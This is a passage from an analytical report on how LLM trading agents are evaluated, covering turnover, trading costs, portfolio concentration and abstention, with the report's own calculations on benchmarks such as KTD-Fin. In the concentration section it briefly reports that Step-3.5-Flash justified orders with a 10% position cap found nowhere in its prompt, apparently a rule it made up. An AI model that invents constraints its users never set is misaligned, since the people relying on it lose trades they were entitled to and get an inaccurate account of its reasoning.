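Weights also change without any trading. If an account has half its money in each of two stocks and one rises 10%, the weights drift to 52.4% and 47.6%. The absolute changes add up to 4.8%, although the agent made no trades. To exclude drift, a harness has to compare the weights after a trade with the weights immediately before it, at the same prices.

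It is unclear from Zhu and colleagues' definition whether they did this. If they compared each day's closing weights with those of the day before, the turnover column includes drift. If a typical stock's daily return differs from the portfolio's by 1.5 percentage points, drift would add about 3.8 (0.015 × 252) to annual turnover, which is more than a quarter of Doubao's figure but less than 4% of Gemini's (own calculation). The table lists a turnover of zero for buying and holding the index, which suggests that drift doesn't count, but Zhu and colleagues may have entered the zero by convention.

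Using target weights in the formula causes the opposite error. An agent that targets 10% in each of ten stocks has the same target weights every day, so its calculated turnover is zero, even though it has to trade every day to bring the weights back to 10%.

### Trading costs

An agent's yearly trading cost as a share of NAV is its two-way turnover multiplied by the average cost per unit traded. At KTD-Fin's fees of 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales, an agent that buys about as much as it sells pays 10 basis points on average. Gemini's turnover of 101 therefore costs about 10% of NAV a year, and Doubao's turnover of 14 costs about 1.4%.

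The table below gives the published turnover and return of all ten models. The other columns are this report's calculations. The holding periods assume a fully invested account, and the last column estimates what each model would have returned from the same trades without fees.

| Model | Two-way turnover | One-way turnover | Holding period (days, at most) | Fees per year | Return | Return without fees |
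|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 101.2 | 50.6 | 5 | 10.1% | 8.3% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.3 | 50.1 | 5 | 10.0% | −3.6% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 6 | 8.5% | −24.2% | −9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 36.7 | 7 | 7.3% | 1.4% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.7 | 21.8 | 12 | 4.4% | 56.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 31.9 | 15.9 | 16 | 3.2% | 85.3% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 16 | 3.2% | 58.8% | 70% |
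| Step-3.5-Flash | 24.7 | 12.3 | 20 | 2.5% | 21.9% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 35 | 1.4% | 61.3% | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 36 | 1.4% | 61.0% | 66% |

Gemini ended the test with 1.08 times its starting money. Adding back fees of 10.1% a year for 2.17 years multiplies this by about 1.25, which gives a return of 35%, close to the index's 36.9%. So fees explain nearly all of Gemini's shortfall against the index. They explain much less of Kimi's shortfall, because Kimi would have lost 9% even without fees. Fees account for only about ten of the 85 percentage points between Doubao's and Kimi's returns.

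These estimates are rough because the published returns and turnovers are medians over several runs, and the two medians for a model may come from different runs. The calculation also leaves out the minimum fee of 5 yuan per order, which applies to purchases below 10,000 yuan (1% of the starting NAV) and sales below about 3,300 yuan (0.33%). If a model spreads its money over a hundred or more stocks, its orders can easily be smaller than that.

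The minimum fee comes to 25 basis points on a 2,000-yuan order, so an agent with Doubao's turnover that placed only orders of that size would pay 3.5% a year instead of 1.4%. Doubao and Qwen have the lowest concentration of the ten models, so they may well have placed many small orders.

The fees in KTD-Fin are also lower than those in some real markets. On the cryptocurrency platform DX Terminal Pro, the fee is 2.3% per trade. At that rate, fees would use up about 28% of an account in a year with Doubao's turnover and about 90% with Gemini's (own calculation).

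In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) show how trading costs affect the returns of a strategy that trades ten large US stocks. The strategy is a fixed rule standing in for an LLM agent, so the results are not evidence of how a real model trades. From January 2023 to June 2024, it returned 147% before costs, 131% at a cost of 10 basis points per unit traded, and 108% at 25 basis points. Holding the stocks returned 120%. These figures imply that two-way turnover was about 47 times the portfolio's value a year, and that the strategy does no better than holding the stocks once costs reach 17 basis points (own calculations).

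That break-even cost is a useful figure to publish next to turnover, because readers can compare it with what their own broker charges:

break-even cost = (ln(final wealth before costs) − ln(final wealth of the benchmark)) / total amount traded relative to NAV

In this example, the strategy's final wealth is 2.47 times the starting amount and the benchmark's is 2.20 times. The strategy traded about 69 times its NAV over the year and a half, so the result is ln(2.47 / 2.20) / 69 = 0.116 / 69, or 0.17%.

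### Is high turnover bad?

The best-known evidence against frequent trading comes from human investors. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%.

Before costs, there was "very little difference" between the performance of the active households and that of households that seldom traded, according to a passage that Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha quote from the study. The active households did worse because of costs, not because they picked worse stocks. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why people traded so much anyway. Economists still dispute this, since a model in which every household acts rationally can reproduce the same gap between returns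 before and after costs.

Every model in KTD-Fin far exceeded that study's threshold for frequent trading. The average household in the study replaced 75% of its portfolio in a year, and frequent traders were those with a monthly turnover above 8.8%, or about 106% a year. Doubao, the least active of the ten models, had a one-way turnover of about 710%. The setup may explain part of the difference, because the harness prompts the models for a decision every trading day.

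KTD-Fin supports the case against high turnover less strongly than it first seems to. The four language models that traded most also had the four lowest returns, but the estimates without fees show that fees alone don't account for those returns, and the pattern looks much less general when the 18 machine-learning baselines are included. Each baseline ranks the stocks by predicted return, holds the top 20, and skips trades whose predicted gain is too small to justify their cost. They trade under the same rules and fees as the language models. The five baselines below span the range.

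| Baseline | Two-way turnover | Return |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 101.7 | 66.4% |
| ALSTM | 95.3 | 22.7% |
| DoubleEnsemble | 72.8 | 73.7% |
| Linear | 15.6 | 29.6% |
| Transformer | 11.2 | 60.4% |

XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, traded as much as Gemini and paid about the same fees, but it returned 66% and Gemini returned 8%. Without fees, the returns would have been about 108% and 35% (own calculation). XGBoost's trades earned enough to pay for themselves and Gemini's didn't, a difference that turnover alone can't show.

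XGBoost's success may still be luck. Its information ratio of 0.31 over 2.17 years gives a t-statistic of about 0.46, far below the usual threshold of 2 (own calculation). Even so, one profitable baseline with a turnover of 102 shows that heavy trading need not lose money at these fees.

A better use of turnover is to work out how large an edge the agent needs. Buying a stock in KTD-Fin and selling it again costs 20 basis points. Gemini holds a stock for five days on average, so its stocks have to earn that back within a week, while Doubao's have about seven weeks. The section on cash holding covers how often an agent has to be right to recover the cost. An agent whose forecasts are good for only a few days has to trade often to use them, and one with no useful forecasts should trade as little as possible.

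Low turnover doesn't prove that an agent is disciplined. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave Step-3.5-Flash only stock aliases and the state of its account, with no market data. It kept everything in cash and returned 0.00%. That was sensible, but an agent whose replies keep breaking the required format also has low turnover. A reader needs the rates of abstention and parse failure to tell these cases apart, and those rates are missing.

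### Overtrading in earlier agents

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for overtrading in two early agents, FinMem and FinAgent. It introduced FINSABER, a backtesting framework that covers US stocks from 2004 to 2024, including companies that were later delisted. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

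FINSABER first selects a group of stocks by a fixed rule, and the agent then decides when to buy and sell each one. The behavioural table covers two of these rules, one that selects stocks with high recent returns (momentum) and one that selects stocks with low volatility.

| Stocks | Agent | Average length of the longest drawdown (days) | Average length of an ordinary drawdown (days) | Alpha | Beta | p-value of alpha |
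|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | FinMem | 210 | 80 | −1.3% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Momentum | FinAgent | 150 | 59 | 6.6% | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Low volatility | FinMem | 177 | 71 | −1.0% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Low volatility | FinAgent | 123 | 39 | −0.2% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Li, Kim and colleagues report that FinMem's commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's, and they blame overtrading for FinMem's negative alpha. The table's caption mentions the commission ratio, but the table has no column for it. Without the actual ratios, readers can't work out how much of the difference in returns came from commissions. None of the four alphas is statistically significant, so the data don't establish that FinMem destroyed value.

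A commission ratio also depends on order size, so it doesn't measure turnover alone. FINSABER charges $0.0049 per share with a minimum of $0.99 per order, so the commission on a $100 stock is about 10 basis points for a $1,000 order and about one for a $10,000 order. FinMem may have traded more than FinAgent, or it may have placed smaller orders. A table of turnover, number of orders and commissions would have shown which.

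### How many studies report costs or turnover

Most studies of LLM trading give readers no way to do this arithmetic. Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies from January 2023 to May 2026 that make claims about trading, portfolios or trading signals. One of them did the first coding and the other checked every entry. They looked for these details in the papers and any linked material:

| Detail | Studies with at least partial information |
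|---|---|
| Timing of orders | 26 of 30 |
| Dates of the data split, or controls on when information was available | 25 of 30 |
| A clear held-out test | 21 of 30 |
| Code, prompts, data or other material | 18 of 30 |
| Costs or turnover | 14 of 30 |

Costs and turnover come last, and the count of 14 is generous. Yao and Zheng write that these studies treat costs or turnover in enough detail for a stress test, but they code all 14 as partial in their study-by-study tables (own count). The other 16, which include the papers on FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents, have no recoverable information on either. Xu and colleagues report a similar finding.

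The audit puts fees, spreads, slippage and turnover into a single category, so it doesn't separately count the studies that report turnover. A study could get partial credit for mentioning a commission without saying how much its agent traded. Studies should report both, because readers need turnover to calculate trading costs from a fee rate, and they can then apply any other level of cost as well.

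### FINRA's guideposts for excessive trading

In the US, FINRA uses two guideposts to judge whether a broker trades too much in a customer's account. They come from earlier court and disciplinary decisions. A turnover rate of six a year, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, "generally is indicative of excessive trading". The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account would have to earn just to pay commissions and other expenses.

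All ten models in KTD-Fin exceed the first guidepost. Doubao has the lowest one-way turnover, at 7.1, and Gemini's is more than eight times the guidepost. None comes near the second guidepost. Gemini has the highest costs, at about 10% of NAV a year, which is half that guidepost.

The two guideposts give different results because trading fees in KTD-Fin are so low. A one-way turnover of six means trading 12 times the account's value in a year, so costs reach 20% of equity only if each trade costs about 1.7% of its value. The average fee in KTD-Fin is about 0.1%, so an agent would need a two-way turnover of 200 to reach a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% (own calculations).

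FINRA applies the guideposts flexibly, and whether trading is excessive depends on the customer. Regulators found a turnover of 3.21 excessive for customers with conservative aims, and in another case a rate as low as 2.10 supported such a finding. A rate of 9.6 was acceptable for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. The cost ratio has no fixed limit either. A ratio of 8.7% was excessive in one case, and FINRA regards ratios above 12% as strong evidence of excessive trading. By the 8.7% case, the cost ratios of Gemini and GLM-5.1 would be excessive for a cautious customer, but the simulated accounts in KTD-Fin have no owners whose aims could be used to judge them.

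The rule also concerns brokers who recommend trades and may earn a commission on each one. A language model earns no commission, so its turnover can't be evidence of the same conflict of interest. The figures also aren't exactly comparable, because FINRA divides purchases by the average monthly investment, whereas the one-way figures for the ten models are half of all weight changes relative to NAV. Doubao and GPT-5.5 are only just above six, so drift alone could determine whether they exceed that threshold.

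For an account's owner, the cost ratio is probably the more useful of the two, since it measures how much trading reduces the account. It has to be calculated from the fees the owner actually pays. At DX Terminal Pro's 2.3% per trade, costs would reach 20% of the account at a two-way turnover of 8.7, which is lower than that of any model in KTD-Fin (own calculation).

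## Concentration

Concentration is the extent to which an account depends on a few holdings. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists also use to measure how far a few companies dominate an industry. It is the sum of the squared weights:

HHI = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

An account with a NAV of 1,000,000 yuan might hold these five stocks:

| Stock | Holding (yuan) | Weight | Squared weight |
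|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| B | 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| C | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| D | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| E | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.2650 |

Squaring gives large positions extra influence, so stock A makes up 40% of the account but 60% of its HHI. An account with everything in one stock has an HHI of 1. One with N equal positions has an HHI of 1/N, so the inverse of an account's HHI is its effective number of positions. This account's is 1/0.265, or 3.8, which means it is about as concentrated as an account with four equal positions.

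### The ten models in KTD-Fin

Zhu and colleagues calculate the HHI at every step and publish the average. The last column below is this report's calculation.

| Model | HHI | Effective positions if fully invested |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0.004 | 250 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.005 | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.012 | 83 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 0.012 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.026 | 38 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.029 | 34 |
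| GLM-5.1 | 0.032 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.037 | 27 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.066 | 15 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.090 | 11 |

Because Doubao's figure is rounded, it could correspond to anywhere from 222 to 286 positions. Holding all 300 stocks in the index in equal parts would give an HHI of 0.0033, so Doubao may have held nearly all of them.

The prompt explicitly allowed the models to put everything into one to three stocks, which would give an HHI of at least 0.33. No model's average HHI was close to that. The machine-learning baselines each hold 20 stocks, which gives an HHI of 0.05 if the positions are equal, and only Gemini and Kimi were more concentrated than that.

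The models may not have chosen their position sizes entirely freely. Some of Step-3.5-Flash's stated reasons for its orders mention a 10% cap on any single stock, but the published prompt and settings contain no such cap. Either the model made up the rule or those runs used different settings.

### Cash

If an account divides its invested share *s* equally among N stocks, each has a weight of s/N, and the HHI is

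HHI = N × (s/N)² = s²/N

Ten equal positions with 80% of the account in cash give 0.2²/10, or 0.004. So do 250 equal positions with no cash. To find out how widely an agent spreads the money it does invest, divide the squared invested share by the HHI:

effective number of positions = s²/HHI

In the KTD-Fin step described earlier, Step-3.5-Flash planned five positions plus some cash, and the two orders shown have target weights of 10%. If the other three positions had the same target, half the account would be in stocks and the HHI would be 0.05. The plain inverse of that HHI gives 20 positions, while the corrected formula gives the correct 5.

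The KTD-Fin column may or may not need this correction, because Zhu and colleagues define the HHI over "current holding weights", which could be shares of NAV or shares of the money in stocks. If they are shares of NAV, the correction would require the missing cash ratio. If they are shares of the money in stocks, the figures already exclude cash, and correcting them again would make the agents look more concentrated than they are.

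Other published figures make it very unlikely that Doubao held ten stocks and kept most of its money in cash. The market contributed 42.5 points to its return, more than to any other model's. Its return and Sharpe ratio also imply a volatility of about 21%, and with only a fifth of its money in stocks, those stocks would need a volatility above 100% to produce that (own calculation). Step-3.5-Flash is less certain, because the market contributed only 29.5 points to its return. It may have held a lot of cash, or it may have been out of the market on some of the best days. If it was 70% invested on average, its effective number of positions is about 41 rather than 83.

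The uncorrected HHI is still useful for judging risk to the whole account. News about individual companies makes the two accounts with an HHI of 0.004 fluctuate about equally, although the collapse of one company would cost the first account 2% of its NAV and the second 0.4%.

### Correlation

The HHI treats ten chip makers the same as ten companies from ten industries. If stocks have equal weights, equal volatility and the same correlation with one another, the number of independent bets that would carry the same risk is

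independent bets = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten stocks with a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more stocks with the same correlation hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

At an assumed correlation of 0.3, Kimi's 11 positions amount to 2.8 independent bets and Doubao's 250 to 3.3 (own calculation). These numbers are close because most of the remaining risk comes from the market, which holding more stocks doesn't remove. Kimi's concentration matters for the risk from events at single companies. If these events give each stock a volatility of 30% a year and are independent between stocks, they give the account a volatility of 30% × √HHI a year, which is 9% for Kimi and 1.9% for Doubao.

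Funds also make concentration harder to measure when agents can buy them, which KTD-Fin does not allow. FXEmpire's *AI Stocks Are Driving the Market* gives an example of a portfolio with 50% in an S&P 500 fund, 20% in a Nasdaq 100 fund, 15% in a technology fund, 10% in a semiconductor fund and 5% in Nvidia shares. Counting each fund as one asset gives an HHI of 0.325, or about three positions, though the funds hold hundreds of companies. It also understates the share of the portfolio in Nvidia, which is about 14% rather than 5% when the shares inside the funds are included.

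### Brief extremes

An average over many steps can hide a short period of extreme concentration. Kimi's average of 0.090 could come from holding 11 equal positions throughout, or from holding 100 equal positions on 504 days and putting the whole account into one stock on the other 44 (own calculation). In the second case, the account could have lost nearly everything on any of those 44 days.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports both the average and the highest weight of the largest position during the test. The agents started with $5,000 and traded roughly 100 stocks from the Nasdaq 100 for one month, without fees. The adaptive agent chooses which tools to use, while the procedural agent follows fixed stages. In some runs, the agents also received genuine news, or news mixed with invented stories about crises and technological breakthroughs. The last column is this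 report's calculation.

| Agent | Share of capital invested | Largest position, average | Largest position, peak | Largest position as a share of invested money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 74.6% | 26.1% | 39.2% | 35% |
| Adaptive, with news | 84.3% | 43.4% | 79.7% | 51% |
| Adaptive, with fake news | 68.8% | 40.6% | 77.1% | 59% |
| Procedural, with fake news | 26.9% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 49% |

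With genuine news, the adaptive agent at one point had four fifths of its capital in a single stock. Its largest position averaged 43.4%, which implies an average HHI of at least 0.19, about twice Kimi's. The news run also had the highest return, 11.6% compared with 7.8% without news, so it would have ranked first on a leaderboard of returns. A single month can't show whether news generally makes agents concentrate more.

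Yan and colleagues credit the procedural agent with keeping its exposure diversified, but the low figures come mainly from cash. About half of the money it did invest was in one stock, much as with the adaptive agent that received news. (This divides one average by another, so it is only approximate.)

### Leverage, volatility and distance from the benchmark

Leverage is the total value of an account's holdings divided by its NAV. An account that borrows to hold the index at twice its NAV has a leverage of 2 but spreads its money across companies just as the index does. Its uncorrected HHI is four times the index's, because *s* is 2 and the formula squares it, while the corrected number of positions stays the same. KTD-Fin doesn't allow borrowing, but some agents in production choose their own leverage, with little regard for volatility (see the section on reading the measures together).

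A more concentrated account can also be less volatile. An account with everything in one utility company has an HHI of 1 and might have a volatility of 15%. An account with twenty equal positions in chip makers has an HHI of 0.05, but its volatility is 39% if each stock has a volatility of 50% and each pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.6.

Active share measures how far an account's holdings differ from a benchmark index. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights in the account and those in the index, so it is 0% for an index fund and 100% for an account that holds none of the index's stocks. Low concentration doesn't mean a low active share, because large indices are concentrated. According to The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*, the ten largest US stocks make up about 40% of the S&P 500. A fund that tracks the index therefore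 has at most about 60 effective positions. An account that holds all 500 stocks in equal parts has only 2% in those ten, so its active share is at least 38% (own calculations).

KTD-Fin doesn't report active share, but its information ratios should provide similar evidence, because they depend on how much the gap between an agent's return and the index's fluctuates. For Doubao, the published figures imply that this gap has a volatility of about 27% (own calculation), which is implausible for an account that probably held most of the index's stocks and whose own volatility was 21%. The other agents' ratios imply similarly volatile gaps, about what would result if their daily returns were uncorrelated with the index's. A one-day mismatch between the dates of the agents' returns and the index's could cause this. If so, the true information ratios are further from zero, and XGBoost's lead over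 the index is less likely to be luck than its ratio of 0.31 suggests.

### When concentration is justified

An agent that knows which ten stocks will do best should not buy 250, because each additional stock dilutes its best ideas and needs a forecast that may be wrong. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) makes the statistical version of this argument. It first calculates how many stocks to hold, then chooses them, and then sets their weights. Portfolios limited in this way did substantially better than portfolios built by the same methods from every available stock.

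Concentration is justified only if the agent's forecasts are good enough to make up for the added risk. Kimi's HHI is 22.5 times Doubao's, so its company-specific risk is √22.5, or 4.7, times as high. To earn as much per unit of that risk, Kimi's average stock would have to beat its expected return by 4.7 times as much as Doubao's. The agent must also base its largest positions on its best forecasts, or those positions will be no better than its smallest.

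The second condition is easy to test with daily records. An evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the weights among the stocks the agent holds and check whether the real portfolio beats the shuffled ones. Wang's test instead kept the weights and swapped the stocks, so it measured the choice of stocks rather than the sizes of the positions.

In KTD-Fin, the more concentrated models were worse at selecting stocks. The rank correlation between HHI and selection alpha is −0.77 (own calculation). Concentration magnifies whatever an agent's choices earn or lose, but doesn't by itself produce a negative alpha. If the models shared a harmful tendency, such as buying stocks that had just jumped, the most concentrated ones would lose the most.

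The HHI also roughly indicates how much luck could move each alpha. Assuming company-specific volatility of 30%, the standard error over the 548 days is about 44 points × √HHI, which is 2.8 points for Doubao, 4.8 for Claude, 8.5 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for Kimi. After adding back fees, the selection losses of Kimi, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are more than three standard errors from zero, and the other seven results are within about two (own calculations).

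This calculation assumes that company-specific returns are independent. The nine styles in the attribution don't include industries, so these returns will be correlated for stocks in the same industry. If their average correlation across a model's holdings were 0.2, only Kimi's loss would still be more than two standard errors from zero. The case against Kimi's concentrated bets is fairly strong, but the evidence on the other models is weaker than it appears from the table of alphas.

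### Stocks that chatbots recommend

KTD-Fin's concentration figures come from blinded runs. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, studied recommendations that used real stock names, as an ordinary investor's would. From August 2025, they asked ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast for portfolios every day. Some prompts asked for stocks that would beat a market index over a year, and others asked the model to manage an existing portfolio. They recorded the answers before the results were known, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes.

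ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia. That implies an HHI of at least 0.07, or at most 14 effective positions (own calculation). Gemini was more concentrated, with a median of 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average, so the correlation problem applies too. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that ChatGPT's portfolio "became even more concentrated" as the model managed it, and that the other models seemed to follow the same pattern.

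In FXEmpire's example, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had about 8.3% in Nvidia, so ChatGPT held more than twice the index's weight. The portfolios also had an average market exposure of 1.6, a risk that the HHI doesn't measure. When Carlin and colleagues asked for an exposure between 0.9 and 1.1, the models kept to the upper end of the range.

These concentrated portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7% over six months. But they beat stocks of similar size, valuation and past momentum by only 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the concentration reflected knowledge. Carlin and colleagues think publicity explains the choices better. The recommended companies had an average of 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for the average company in the study's database.

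If agents concentrate their holdings in famous companies because they recognize them, hiding the company names should reduce concentration. Zhu and colleagues report that when Step-3.5-Flash could see the names, it put too much weight on large companies that it remembered. They give no HHI for those runs, but an agent that sees real names may well be more concentrated than KTD-Fin's HHI column suggests.

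Other studies find that AI advice makes people diversify more. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that more people would hold diversified stock funds if they followed GPT-5.2's advice. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used trading records from a US wealth platform whose assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks to index funds. The return they lost to poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified.

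The questions probably explain much of the disagreement. Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks that would beat the market, and a model can hardly answer that by recommending an index fund. The studies also use different baselines. Carlin and colleagues compare the recommendations with the index, while Baldinger measures how real investors' holdings changed. A portfolio of 20 stocks is poorly diversified next to the S&P 500 but would be an improvement for someone who owned three. Trading agents usually get a request closer to the one in Carlin's study, since their prompts tell them to pick stocks and maximize a score.

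## Cash holding and abstention

KTD-Fin measures inactivity in two ways. The cash ratio is the average share of NAV that an agent keeps in cash, so an account that is 40% in cash for half the run and fully invested for the other half has a cash ratio of 20%. The abstention rate is the fraction of steps at which the agent places no order.

The two measures are easy to confuse because several different situations look like caution:

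| Situation | What happens | Counts as abstention in KTD-Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | The agent sells a stock and keeps the money | No, because it placed an order |
| Leaving a full portfolio unchanged | The agent is content with its stocks and submits nothing | Yes |
| Declining for lack of evidence | The agent finds no trade worth making and submits nothing | Yes |
| Failing to produce a valid order | The reply still breaks the format after all retries | Yes |

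Zhu and colleagues define the abstention rate over steps with no orders "after retries", so it includes format failures. Readers can't subtract these failures because the parse-failure rate is unpublished. Such failures hardly matter in rta-bench-1, where only 4 of 4,394 steps had no usable reply, all in runs of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

An agent may deliberately abstain because it is satisfied with its portfolio or because it sees no opportunity, and telling these cases apart requires the agent's reasons. The KTD-Fin prompt asks for an overall reason of at least 20 characters with every submission, even an empty one, so the reasons should be in the logs.

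Two agents with the same abstention rate can carry very different risks. Suppose each starts with 1,000,000 yuan in cash and trades on 10 of 100 steps. Agent A buys 100,000 yuan of stocks each time and ends up with no cash, while agent B buys 5,000 yuan each time and keeps 95% of its cash.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cash after the last purchase | 0% | 95% |
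| Loss if all stocks then fall 20% | 200,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |

Much like agent A, Llama 3.2 3B stayed invested and rarely traded. According to Wang, it bought or sold between 1 and 20 times in each run, and in most runs it picked a single stock and kept it. A run has between 43 and 51 steps, so the model placed no order on more than half of them (own calculation). It would look like the most careful of the six models on a leaderboard that reported only abstention.

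### The break-even hit rate

A trade is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose a stock typically moves 1.5% in a day, and an agent that forecasts the direction correctly gains that much and otherwise loses it. Then:

expected gain = hit rate × move − (1 − hit rate) × move − cost

Setting this to zero gives the hit rate at which the agent breaks even:

break-even hit rate = ½ + cost / (2 × move)

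At KTD-Fin's round-trip cost of 20 basis points, a one-day trade needs a hit rate above 0.5 + 0.20/3.0, or 56.7%, to do better than break even. Longer trades need a lower hit rate, because prices move further while the cost stays the same. If daily moves are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of the holding period. The table uses the longest average holding periods that the turnover of Gemini-3.1-Pro (5 days) and Doubao-Seed-2.0 (36 days) allows. Its last column applies the 4.6% round-trip cost of DX Terminal Pro to the same moves (own calculations).

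| Holding period | Typical move | Break-even at 0.20% | Break-even at 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5% | 56.7% | Impossible |
| 5 days | 3.4% | 53.0% | Impossible |
| 36 days | 9.0% | 51.1% | 75.6% |

Cryptocurrencies usually move more than large stocks, so the last column overstates the difficulty for agents on that platform. But it still shows why an agent that pays such fees should refuse most short trades, however good its forecasts are.

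The formula assumes that gains and losses are equally large. If they differ, the break-even hit rate is (loss + cost) / (gain + loss). An agent that gains 3% when it is right and loses 1% when it is wrong needs to be right only 30% of the time. Evaluators should also measure the gain against what the agent would otherwise hold. In a rising market most stocks go up, so an agent that swaps one stock for another needs the new one to beat the old one by more than the cost of the swap.

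In rta-bench-1, the agents' purchases and sales beat the S&P 500 fund SPY over the next five trading days only 50% of the time. The average result was −0.10% before costs, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. By this measure, the typical trade didn't cover its costs, and the agents would probably have done better by placing fewer orders.

### The no-trade region

Costs also make it sensible to tolerate small departures from a target. Suppose an investor wants 60% in stocks and rising prices push the share to 61%. Selling the extra 1% costs money and reduces the risk very little. In portfolio theory, when costs are proportional to the amount traded, the best policy is to do nothing while the share stays within a band around the target, called the no-trade region. When the share leaves the band, the investor trades just enough to return to its nearest edge.

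For an investor who divides money between stocks and cash and has no changing forecasts, a standard approximation for small costs is:

half-width of the band = (3 / (4 × risk aversion) × target² × (1 − target)² × round-trip cost)^(1/3)

Risk aversion is a number that rises with the investor's caution, and 3 is a moderate value. With a target of 60% and KTD-Fin's cost of 0.20%, the half-width is 3.1 percentage points, so the investor does not trade between about 57% and 63%. At a cost of 4.6%, the band runs from about 51% to 69%. Because the width grows with the cube root of the cost, a cost 23 times as high makes the band only 2.8 times as wide (own calculations), and even a very low fee justifies a noticeable band.

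If stocks start at 60% of the portfolio, they would have to outperform cash by about 14% before their share reached the upper edge of the narrower band (own calculation), which can take months. An investor with no new information would rarely place an order, so an abstention rate close to 1 would be correct.

An agent whose forecasts change has to trade more often because its target moves, but a small change in a stock's forecast still doesn't justify an order. Zhu and colleagues built such a rule into their machine-learning baselines, which rebalance only above a threshold of 0.06 (the paper doesn't give the unit). The language models had no such threshold, only prompt instructions not to buy more of a stock already near its target weight and to do less or nothing when their cash or sellable shares are uncertain.

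The prompt also tells the models to keep 1% to 3% in cash when they open positions, to cover fees and rounding. A KTD-Fin agent holding 2% in cash would therefore be following that instruction, not expressing a view about the market.

### Selective prediction

Researchers who study when a model should decline to answer call the problem selective prediction. They report accuracy together with coverage, the share of cases that the model answers:

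coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective accuracy = correct answers / cases answered

Accuracy and coverage are each easy to improve alone. A model can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, or reach full coverage by guessing at the rest.

Suppose an agent makes 100 one-day forecasts. It is right on 70% of the 20 forecasts with the highest confidence, 60% of the next 30, and 50% of the remaining 50. It can put 10,000 yuan into each trade. As above, the typical move is 1.5% and the cost is 0.20%.

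| Forecasts traded | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most trusted | 20% | 70% | 800 yuan |
| The 50 most trusted | 50% | 64% | 1,100 yuan |
| All 100 | 100% | 57% | 100 yuan |

Accuracy is highest at a coverage of 20%, but profit is highest at 50%. The 30 forecasts between those two cutoffs are right more often than the break-even rate of 56.7%, so skipping them gives up profit. The last 50 are right less often than that, and trading on them loses nearly all the profit made on the first 50. The overall accuracy of 57% is just above break-even, even though half of the trades lose money on average. An agent can choose the right cutoff only if its confidence is calibrated, or at least ranks its forecasts in the right order.

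Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026), in *FinAbstain*, describe a forecasting system built around this idea. Separate LLM agents examine company filings, news, price data and risks, and another checks their claims against the sources. Each gives probabilities for a fall, a neutral outcome or a rise. The system then calculates an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 from six ingredients:

- disagreement between the agents
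- contradictions in the retrieved evidence
- differences between repeated answers to the same question
- low relevance of the retrieved documents
- how evenly the combined forecast spreads probability over the three outcomes
- the recent gap between confidence and accuracy

The system gives a forecast if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it can look for more evidence, abstain, reduce the position or refer the case to a human analyst. The designers set the threshold on earlier data, either to minimize errors while meeting a minimum coverage or to minimize a combined penalty for bad trades and abstentions. The system always refers cases with strongly contradictory evidence for human review, even when the forecast looks certain.

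Torres and colleagues write that the system reduces exposure "by 1-U", where U is the uncertainty. This wording needs correcting before anyone builds the system. Taken literally, it would cut a position by 40% at an uncertainty of 0.6 but by only 20% at 0.8. They probably mean that the system multiplies the position by 1 − U.

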